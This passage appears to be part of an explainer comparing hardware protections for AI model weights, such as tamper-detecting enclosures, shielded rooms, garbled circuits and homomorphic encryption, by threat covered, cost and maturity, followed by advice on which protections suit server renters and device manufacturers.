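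| MIT in-memory block | Weights on the bus and values during computation | People who tap the bus or measure the chip | Larger, more expensive chip; some loss of speed and efficiency | Resisted millions of attempts by its designers |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure | The chip and its memory | People who open the device | Weight, a battery and harder repairs | Established for devices that hold keys; no AI version known to RAND in 2024 |
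| Shielded and guarded room | Emissions and access to the hardware | People outside the room | Special construction, racks and staff | Established for classified data; draft standard for AI |
| Garbled circuits | Weights and intermediate results | The device itself and anyone who measures it | About 4,800 bytes per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, new for every inference | FPGA prototype with leakage tests |
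| Homomorphic encryption | Weights, if the owner encrypts them | The device itself and anyone who measures it | Thousands of times slower or more; the key holder must decrypt each result | Working software and special chips, mostly for protecting inputs |

A company that rents servers gains most from confidential computing, because compromised software is a more likely threat than an attacker with an antenna, but it still has to trust anyone with physical access to the hardware. If it owns the building, it can add shielding and guards. A manufacturer whose customers keep the device can't control the room it's kept in, and garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption are too slow for most of its products. It usually has to rely on masking, with a tamper-detecting enclosure if the model is valuable enough.
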